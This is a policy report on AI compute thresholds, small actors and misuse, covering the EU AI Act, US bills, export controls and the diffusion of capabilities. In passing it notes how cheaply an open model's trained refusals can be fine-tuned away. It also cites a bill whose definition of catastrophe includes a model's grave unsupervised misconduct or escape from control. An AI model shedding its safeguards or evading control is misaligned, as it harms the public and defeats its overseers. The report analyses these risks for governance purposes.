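# Small Groups, Public Data and Dangerous AI Capabilities: What Governance Assumes about Scale

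## Small actors, public resources and scale: the terms of the question

Many laws and proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to models that took an enormous amount of computation to train. The European Union sets the threshold for its strictest duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). Few organisations can afford that much computation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Supporters of such thresholds see the expense as an advantage because it lets regulators leave small companies, universities and individual researchers alone, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues.

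Clearview AI, a small company, copied billions of photographs from public websites and built a search engine for faces. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person. The journalist Kashmir Hill writes in *A secretive startup's quest to end privacy through facial recognition* that this took no technological breakthrough, because the necessary tools were already available online. Such a system needs far fewer than 10^25 operations.

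The two facts are compatible, since lawmakers wrote the thresholds with other dangers in mind. But they raise the question of how far danger depends on scale, which can mean computing power, money, data or staff. Clearview, for example, had a tiny staff but an enormous amount of data. In this report, a small actor is a person, group or firm with few people and little money compared with a leading AI company, whatever its intentions. A dangerous capability is an ability that could seriously harm individuals or society if someone misused it, from identifying strangers to attacking computer networks.

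The belief that danger requires concentrated resources consists of four assumptions. The building assumption is that only organisations with large resources can create a dangerous capability. The copying assumption is that those who create one can keep others from obtaining it. The use assumption is that doing harm with a capability one already has also takes scarce resources or skill. The accountability assumption is that the responsible parties are few, identifiable and within reach of the authorities. Any of these can be false while the others are true. For example, a model might be very expensive to build but free to copy, and the copy might still be useless to someone without a laboratory.

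### What a capability is made of

A working AI capability needs data, a model, computing power, skill, a way to reach victims or customers, and someone willing to go ahead. Some of these are now almost free.

Raw data is the clearest case of a resource open to small actors. The largest developers train mostly on publicly available material, and anyone who can write a program to collect it can get much of the same material. Good data is more expensive. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of CoCounsel, a legal assistant, for which lawyers, other specialists and engineers spent six months refining about 30,000 legal questions. Many different models are also free to download. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that Meta's Llama family alone had passed a billion downloads by March 2025. They conclude that the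 resource barrier "has collapsed" through downloadable models, consumer hardware and paid online access, which is a fair description of using and altering existing models but not of making a leading one.

Computing power has the widest range of prices. The computing power for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, notes that ten V100 chips, an old type of data-centre processor, could be bought on eBay for "mere thousands of dollars".

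The skill required is harder to estimate. Published software now does much of what once required a research group. Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that Clearview's technical founder had previously made Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people's heads. But one success is weak evidence about the skill required, because nobody has counted the people of similar background who tried something comparable and failed.

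The last two inputs are not technical. A fraudster who can imitate someone's voice perfectly still needs a telephone number to call and an account to receive the money, and a company needs customers. The other input is willingness. Google and Facebook had both developed face search internally years before Clearview, but held it back. Hill calls what the start-up did "ethical arbitrage", because it was ready to do what richer firms had declined to do. When reluctance is what holds a capability back, the need for a large budget offers no protection, and a count of operations cannot be used to identify an actor who lacks that reluctance.

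### Training, running and copying a model

Current AI models are very large collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how the system turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. A language model trains on vast quantities of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The first and longest stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

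Inference means running a trained model, as when it generates an answer to a user's question. A single request costs a tiny fraction of what training did, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the cost of training by several orders of magnitude. A small actor that runs a model only for its own use does not face that larger total.

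Some companies keep their models' parameters secret and sell access over the internet. Others publish the parameters, creating open-weight models that anyone can download, run and change. The developer cannot then recall the copies or see what people do with them, and its safeguards (trained refusals, filters and account monitoring) are easier to remove or are not included in the download.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, chosen set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. The extra training can be brief because the model already has its general abilities.

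In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The safety report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly spent about $10,000 to fine-tune its V3 model on the reasoning of its R1 model, excluding the cost of pre-training V3. Other researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a leading system. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread existing frontier capabilities even when the original developer never published its model's parameters.

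### The arithmetic of training

The unit for all this is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP per second is a different thing, a speed.) For most language models a short formula gives the training compute, meaning the total number of operations:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. It then works backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) follows the usual convention of counting twice as many operations for this backward pass as for the forward pass, which adds the other 4.

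Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, roughly the dimensions of the larger Llama 3 model that Meta (2024) made openly available:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose now that somebody downloads the model and fine-tunes all of it on 10 million tokens, about the length of a hundred novels:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (10^7) = 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP

The second job is 1.5 million times smaller than the first, because the parameter counts cancel and leave a ratio of 15 trillion tokens to 10 million.

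Converting operations into time requires the hardware's speed. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips by the duration, the peak speed and the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. An Nvidia H100, a common accelerator chip specialised for this arithmetic, has a listed peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that peak, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. One H100 would need about 500 years for the original training and about three hours for the fine-tuning. Ten thousand would finish the original training in 18 days.

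The three-hour estimate counts only arithmetic, so it is somewhat optimistic. Fine-tuning every parameter of such a large model takes more memory than one such accelerator has. In practice, people split the job across several chips or change only a small part of the model, and neither approach changes the estimate's order of magnitude.

The known errors in the formula are also tiny compared with a factor of 1.5 million. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) puts the formula's true multiplier between 5 and 8 for most language models. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations individually and got totals 12 per cent above the formula's for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20 per cent above it for a 70-billion-parameter model. An error of 20 per cent could still matter to a developer just under a legal threshold.

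Two departures are bigger. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula counts only those active parameters. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists one, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. For 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would wrongly give a figure thirty times higher.

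The other departure is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and the developer's program rewards the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts the operations in one version of this process. For each token generated, the forward pass that writes the answer takes 2 operations per parameter, a second forward pass to compare it with a reference model takes 2 more, and an ordinary training step takes 6, for a total of 10.

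Inference needs only the forward pass. A 1,000-token answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1.4 × 10^14 operations. The same accelerator could do that arithmetic in a third of a second, though in practice the answer takes longer because moving the parameters in and out of memory is slow. More recent "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before answering, which improves performance but uses more computation during inference. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, cite this as one reason pre-training compute has become a poorer guide to what a system can do.

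### Building, adapting and renting

A small actor can come by a capability in three ways, and the arithmetic bears on each differently.

Small groups cannot build a leading general-purpose model from scratch, but they can build some smaller or more specialised systems. Training a language model with 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which a hundred accelerators could complete in about five days. A system with one narrow purpose, such as matching faces, can take far less. So the claim that only large organisations can build a dangerous capability may be true when the danger comes from broad competence and false when it comes from doing one thing well.

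The factor of 1.5 million applies to adapting somebody else's model. The original developer has already paid for the 500 accelerator-years, so the adapter pays only for the three hours and for assembling the examples. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* describes fine-tuning as feasible for most firms. An adapter who works from downloaded parameters also needs no account. Zhang and colleagues stress that they therefore leave no record with a provider, which makes misuse harder to trace.

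Renting means sending requests to a model on somebody else's machines. It requires the least equipment and gives access to the strongest commercially available systems. Zhang and colleagues quote a price of $2.50 per million input tokens for GPT-5.4, a capable OpenAI model from early 2026. But renters are also the most exposed small actors, because the provider can refuse their requests, keep logs and close their accounts.

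These routes overlap, since some providers let customers fine-tune a rented model, and distillation lets a renter train a separate model on the rented one's outputs. But the route still affects how far regulation reaches. A rule for the companies that train leading models reaches renters through those companies. It reaches people who adapt published models only if it governs what gets published, and it hardly reaches builders of narrow tools.

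### Harm to individuals and harm on a mass scale

Lawmakers writing about "frontier" models have in mind dangers on the scale of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). Most documented misuse instead harms a particular person, such as someone defrauded with a cloned voice, blackmailed with a fabricated picture or identified by a stranger from a photograph. People already do this with small tools. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the safety report's list includes scams, extortion, defamation and sexual images made without consent, disproportionately of women and girls.

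Puri, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated how much computing power it would take to generate the material for historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), voice fraud and faked imagery. He broke each case into the texts, pictures and recordings it would need, then measured what it takes to generate them on a V100 chip with AI models of under 30 billion parameters. Ten such chips were enough for every campaign, even at his upper estimates. He also measured ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures and training recommendation engines, and each of these jobs took more computing power than any of the campaigns. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop this ordinary work.

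The simulation measured the cost of producing the material but not whether it would fool anyone. Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models of this size are good enough for all the campaigns. There is little doubt that they are good enough for some, given how many such frauds have already happened.

The line between the two classes of harm is not sharp. Frauds against single firms can add up to large losses. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023, though there is no way to tell how much of that involved AI. A flood of disinformation may also damage an election without injuring anyone in particular. But the distinction matters for judging laws. The fact that a small group can ruin a person's life with a downloaded image generator does not show that it could cause a mass-casualty event, and a threshold designed to prevent mass-casualty events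 has not failed because harm to individuals continues. The evidence on catastrophic harm is much thinner. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it remains hard to assess how far material obstacles still hold novices back.

### Sources of evidence

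No single kind of evidence can settle the matter. Legal texts show whom a rule covers, and theory can explain why a capability should stay scarce or spread, but neither shows which has happened. Case histories show that something was possible at least once, though they over-represent projects that succeeded and became known. Researchers can run controlled experiments comparing people with and without AI help, but for the gravest harms they must stop well short of the real act. Benchmarks and prices are easy to track over time, but developers can tune a model to do well on a test, and the safety report warns of an "evaluation gap" between results before release and performance in use.

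Incident reports describe real events, but they are incomplete because victims keep quiet and investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. Court judgments and fines are better documented, but they cover only operators who have been identified.

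## The texts: what laws and proposals assume about scale

Statutes on advanced AI seldom contain a theory of where danger comes from, but their definitions determine who owes a duty. Each definition works as intended only if certain things are true, so a close reading of the definitions shows what the law assumes.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, divides general-purpose models into two classes. The maker of any such model must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", the maker must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

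Estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pre-training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the Act also counts compute used for anything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. A company therefore cannot stay under the threshold by shifting work to later stages.

The compute threshold also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds it may argue that the model poses no such risk, and the European Commission may designate a model below it, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The grounds for designation include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The Act can therefore cover a dangerous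 model trained with less compute, but someone has to notice the model first, and several of the listed grounds also measure size or popularity.

Designation also applies only to general-purpose models. As a rough test, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. At the speeds worked out earlier, a hundred H100 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in about a month, so this lower threshold covers fairly small firms, though their duties are light. A face-matching system like Clearview's is outside these rules at any size because it doesn't generate anything.

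Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties of their own, only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The three-hour fine-tuning job took 4.2 × 10^18, or 500,000 times less. Fine-tuning away a model's trained refusals would fall far below the threshold. The Act also exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from some of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

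In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) says the 10^25 threshold works only if someone can reliably measure or report training compute, the threshold separates riskier systems from safer ones, and it continues to do so as the field advances. Ansari doubts all three conditions. The compute behind leading systems has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it to 10^26.

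### The American order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first legal instrument with a compute threshold. If training a model took more than 10^26 operations, the developer had to tell the federal government who held the parameters, how the company protected them and how the model had done in safety tests. The order also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at their listed peak speed. It relied on cloud companies to report large training jobs, which, as Ansari notes, they can do only if they can recognise one.

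For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes and proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These specialised models are far smaller than chatbots, so the higher threshold alone would have missed them all. The clause is unusual among the texts discussed here because it covers the possibility that a narrow tool could become dangerous at a modest scale. President Trump revoked the order, along with many others, when he took office in January 2025. State legislation kept the higher threshold, but neither California's law nor the main federal bill includes a separate one for biological models.

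### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have since enacted laws on the most powerful models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's Senate Bill 53 came first, in 2025. It covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk.

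The revenue test was a late addition. A California Assembly committee set it at $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September 2025, the bill's authors had raised it to $500 million to address opposition (California Assembly, 2025). They had also excluded models below the compute line and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030.

The law also addresses a narrow range of dangers. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The law leaves much of the judgement about such risks to frontier companies. According to Ziosi and colleagues (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the state trusts these companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the expertise,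 and it gives public bodies the power to check.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the three laws as one emerging framework with largely shared definitions. They differ in some details, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Earlier texts were broader. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on compute providers and auditors as well as developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out, whereas SB 53 and RAISE bind only developers. SB 1047 also covered modified models, and would have treated a model as new once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5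 million. A $10,000 job like the one DeepSeek reportedly ran would have fallen far below that threshold.

### The bills in Congress

The federal text with the most exact definitions is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July. The base tier of its three tiers covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. To count as "large", a developer and its affiliates must also have taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in that time. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a blog post on the bill, puts roughly five companies in the top tier.

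The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with each tier. Developers in every tier must publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents. Large developers must also publish a risk framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must also give a licensed outside verifier continuing access to their records. Fines can reach $1 million per violation per day. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce may suspend its development or use.

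An earlier draft, from June, tested only revenue. The same blog post objected that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no income could have trained frontier models without any obligations under that draft. The July text has no revenue floor in the base tier, but a company with no income would still fall outside the upper two tiers, which require both revenue and spending. The spending test resembles a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) to regulate businesses rather than individual models, for example based on their yearly spending on AI research.

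Three details of the July text matter for small actors. The first is how it counts fine-tuning. The bill adds the operations used in the original training to those used in any later modification "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Suppose a student downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it on one machine. The total is above the bill's threshold, so on one reading the student now has a frontier model, and thousands of hobbyists would become frontier developers in the same way. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained a model using that much computing power, and the student used almost none of it. This second reading seems more natural, and it leaves the student without duties.

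The thresholds can also only go up. An official would review them every two years and could "increase" them by regulation, taking into account, among other things, advances in algorithmic efficiency. But when algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same ability, which is a reason to lower the thresholds. The European Commission, by contrast, can adjust the EU's threshold in either direction.

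The definition of catastrophe uses California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also requires one of three things: help with a weapon that "is not publicly available", grave misconduct by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. It excludes information that anyone could find in similar form elsewhere. Whatever the model's size, the definition doesn't cover a thousand separate frauds, because they are not a single incident, or a stalker who uses a model to find someone's house, because the stalker is closely overseeing the model.

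Obernolte said that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). By December 2026, Trahan had proposed a revised version without him, and there were two other proposals. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The July text of FRONTIER would have overridden stronger state laws, but none of the three would do so.

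The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models cause third parties through unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the draft's targets as "frontier models" and "frontier labs" and gives no numerical threshold. Whatever threshold the sponsors choose, the testing provision assumes that the developer is a company with premises where evaluators can work. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before the release of an advanced model.

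Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated a bill that leaked in October. The bill sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, according to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI. Sacks wrote that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post carried in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A rough calculation gives his concern some support. Performing 10^25 operations would take one H100 about 7 million hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Staff, data and failed attempts cost extra, but a well-funded start-up can already pay that much. At 10^26 operations, the computing would cost $140 million. Anthropic's earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* argued for exempting start-ups below a certain revenue or research budget.

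Safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the draft was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had promised to rewrite the passage on overriding state law. The safety advocates' criticism is compatible with the other camp's complaint that the draft was too broad, which was about who owes duties rather than what those duties are.

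### Chips, a treaty and promises

Export controls restrict hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Under the 2023 version of the rule, a chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800, with further tests for chips that have high performance relative to their area. An H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). The V100, the old chip on which Puri ran his simulated fraud and disinformation campaigns, scores 2,000 (125 × 16) and needs no such licence.

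Ansari notes that the controls give officials no way to check who uses a chip after its sale, spot diversion through third countries, or stop buyers from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips, though the controls depend on all of these abilities. The government has tried to close the rental gap with a rule, in effect since November 19, 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Diversion remains a concern, and in early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed.

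The most restrictive proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. The paper proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and put runs above 10^22 under supervision. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. At the speeds given earlier, 16 H100s would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24.

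A small business could afford sixteen chips. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would let ever smaller groups build what the ban is meant to prevent. They therefore take seriously the possibility that scale will stop being a barrier, but their treaty still depends on chips that inspectors can count. Ansari finds that the devices best suited to verifying a treaty, such as meters built into the chip, are the least mature. One estimate he cites is that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

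Voluntary commitments need no definition of scale, because companies decide for themselves whether to take part. In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would test new models and protect their parameters, but only for models more powerful than anything then on the market. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, which ARI (2026) published, a coalition of advocacy groups complained that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, made a related argument for a law placing independent monitors in all companies. The White House has also moved beyond promises by setting a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors.

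### Where the four assumptions come from

A legislator may have good reasons to leave small actors out of a law without thinking they are harmless. Compliance is expensive, other laws may cover them, and a threshold may be meant only as a filter that prompts closer scrutiny, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds* recommends. The four assumptions therefore describe what must be true for an instrument to prevent the dangers it names without help from other rules, rather than what anyone believes.

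| Instrument | Trigger and main duty | Who falls outside | What must be true | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP or designation: test, reduce risks, report | Makers of narrow tools; most people who modify models | Danger grows with compute, or the Commission spots the exceptions | Building, copying |
| 2023 US order (revoked) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology: report | Everyone below; users | Developers and cloud firms recognise and report large runs | Building, accountability |
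| State laws | 10^26 operations, with more duties for high revenue: publish, report | Small models; users and most modifiers | Companies disclose honestly | Building, accountability |
| FRONTIER (July text) | 10^26 operations, then revenue and spending: report, audit, verify | The same, plus diffuse harms | Developers keep control of their models | Building, copying, accountability |
| SAFE AI and MONITOR | Frontier or advanced models: government tests or a licence | Developers behind the frontier | Officials can stop a model before it spreads | All but use |
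| Anthropic's draft | 10^25 operations, according to Sacks: outside evaluation | Developers below the line | A court can act before a model spreads | All but use |
| Export controls | Chip performance and destination: licence | Owners of old chips; users of downloaded models | Officials can trace chips and rented computing | Building, accountability |
| MIRI's treaty | 10^24 FLOP: ban; over 16 H100s: monitoring | Owners of a few chips | States can find nearly all clusters | Building, in a weaker form; accountability |
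| Voluntary commitments | A company's signature: its own tests | Everyone who has not signed | The dangerous developers are the ones who sign | Building, copying |

The building assumption follows from the thresholds. If a group could create a catastrophic capability with 10^22 operations, a law that starts at 10^26 would not cover it, because the threshold is ten thousand times higher. The EU's power of designation and the old biological threshold reduce the reliance on this assumption, and the treaty lowers the scale at which it has to hold.

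The copying assumption shows in how the laws place nearly all duties on the original developer and few on anyone else. Those duties are enough if the model stays on the developer's machines, or if every copy keeps its safeguards. FRONTIER requires large developers to secure "nonpublic model weights" and lists the release of parameters among the changes that may call for a fresh risk assessment. Once the weights are public, however, an emergency order addressed to the developer does not affect the copies. A licence like MONITOR's comes early enough to matter, provided that the regulator foresees what people will do with a published model and that no unlicensed developer abroad publishes a comparable one.

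The compute thresholds in these instruments impose no duties on people who only use a finished model. Other parts of the AI Act regulate some users according to what they do with a system, and the export rules restrict certain customers. For mass-casualty weapons, the omission makes sense if a user would still need materials, equipment and training that are hard to get. This is the use assumption, the least explicit of the four. It matters most where the copying assumption is weakest, because once a capable model is free to download, the remaining barrier is the difficulty of using it for harm.

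Enforcement rests on the accountability assumption, since fines of $1 million a day, audits and incident reports all assume a company with an address, assets and a reputation. The compute figures also come mostly from the companies. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to verify a developer's reported compute, or even to establish that it had disclosed every relevant run. This matters little with five well-known firms, because their data centres are hard to hide and their employees may talk, but it would matter a great deal with five thousand.

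### Rules that ignore size

Other laws apply to what someone does. Fraud and unauthorised access to computers are crimes whatever equipment the offender uses. The AI Act itself bans building face-recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. Many countries punish sharing intimate images without consent, including fabricated ones. The July FRONTIER text is evidently meant to allow both kinds of rule, since it limits the states' power over catastrophic risk from frontier models but preserves generally applicable laws and state rules on how people deploy and use AI.

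A rule on conduct does not depend on assumptions about compute. It applies equally to a model trained from scratch, a modified download and a rented service, so it leaves no gap in the law even if the building and copying assumptions are both wrong. But it depends far more on accountability than a threshold does. A threshold gives the regulator a short list of companies to watch in advance, while a prohibition on conduct may apply to millions of people, and the regulator usually notices violators only after they have hurt someone. That delay is tolerable for harms that a court can partly repair by ordering compensation or the deletion of a database. It is much less tolerable for an attack that kills thousands, which is the best reason for having thresholds.

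## The theory: why capabilities might stay concentrated or spread

A legal threshold on training compute can prevent a danger only while nobody can create it with a training run below the threshold. Better chips and training methods keep reducing the size of the run needed, but they also help the largest companies build even stronger models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes both effects in a simple model. Much of the disagreement over thresholds is about which effect matters more.

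### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, hardware prices determine how many operations a developer's training budget buys, and the efficiency of the training method determines how well the finished system performs. Both improve over time. Training a classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

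The access effect is that any given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that any given sum buys better performance, for rich and poor developers alike. Pilz and colleagues imagine large investors who pay for record-sized runs, secondary companies with sizeable budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. If a dangerous ability appears once performance passes a certain level, the large investors reach that level first, followed by the secondary companies and eventually individuals as training gets cheaper. By then the large investors have reached higher levels of performance and may have discovered another new ability.

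The model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of improvements at the same time, and that people use only models they trained themselves. In reality the leaders raise their spending and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. Publishing a model's parameters narrows it by immediately giving the model's abilities to people who could never have trained it. Pilz and colleagues concede that some dangerous abilities may appear first in small, specialised systems. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train, roughly a thousandth of what the language model GPT-3 took in the same year.

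### A worked example

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training today, and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it is:

C(t) = 10^26 / g^t

The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of k in ln k / ln g years. If g is 3, it falls to 10^25 FLOP after 2.1 years and to 10^23 after 6.3. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. If g is 60, the same falls take 0.6 and 1.7 years.

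Meanwhile the leader buys more hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute, and Google DeepMind's policy writers wrote in a joint article that pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. The table assumes that the leader starts at 10^26 FLOP and quadruples its training compute every year, while a small developer stays at 10^23 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Years until 10^23 FLOP is enough | Leader's training compute when 10^23 is enough |
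|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 6.3 | 6 × 10^29 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 × 10^27 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1 × 10^27 |

In every row, the small developer gains the ability but is further behind the leader than before. With a threefold fall, the leader's compute advantage grows from a thousandfold to six millionfold before the small developer gains the ability. With a sixtyfold fall, it grows only to about ten thousandfold, because the wait is much shorter.

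The threefold row may be unrealistic for the leader, because a run of 6 × 10^29 FLOP would cost about $100 billion at the H100 rental price used earlier, even with hardware becoming 1.4 times cheaper each year. Growth could well slow before then, but it hasn't yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that computing bills are growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

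Cheaper hardware also helps small developers. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold a year and the price of each operation falls 1.4-fold, the cost of the ability falls 4.2-fold a year. A $140 million training run would then cost $140,000 in under five years. With no change in hardware prices, the same drop would take 6.3 years.

Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP because of this ability. Within a year or so, even at the slow rate, developers could create the ability with compute well below the threshold, without trying to evade the law. The access effect therefore makes a fixed threshold a poor way to track who has an old ability. But the performance effect keeps the leaders above the threshold, so the law still covers them when they discover a new one.

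### How quickly the requirement falls

The range from 3 to 60 is wide partly because researchers measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates at the low end, which imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year.

The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the least compute any model had used to reach each of several scores on a general index of ability, and measures how fast those records fell. The weighted average was sixtyfold a year, with weights the author chose by judgement, and the median was sixteenfold. Some of the record-setting models may have learned from stronger ones through distillation. Epoch AI notes that the usual compute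 count for a distilled model leaves out the compute that went into its teacher. Part of the sixtyfold rate could therefore be help from the leaders, and a group without that help would probably progress more slowly.

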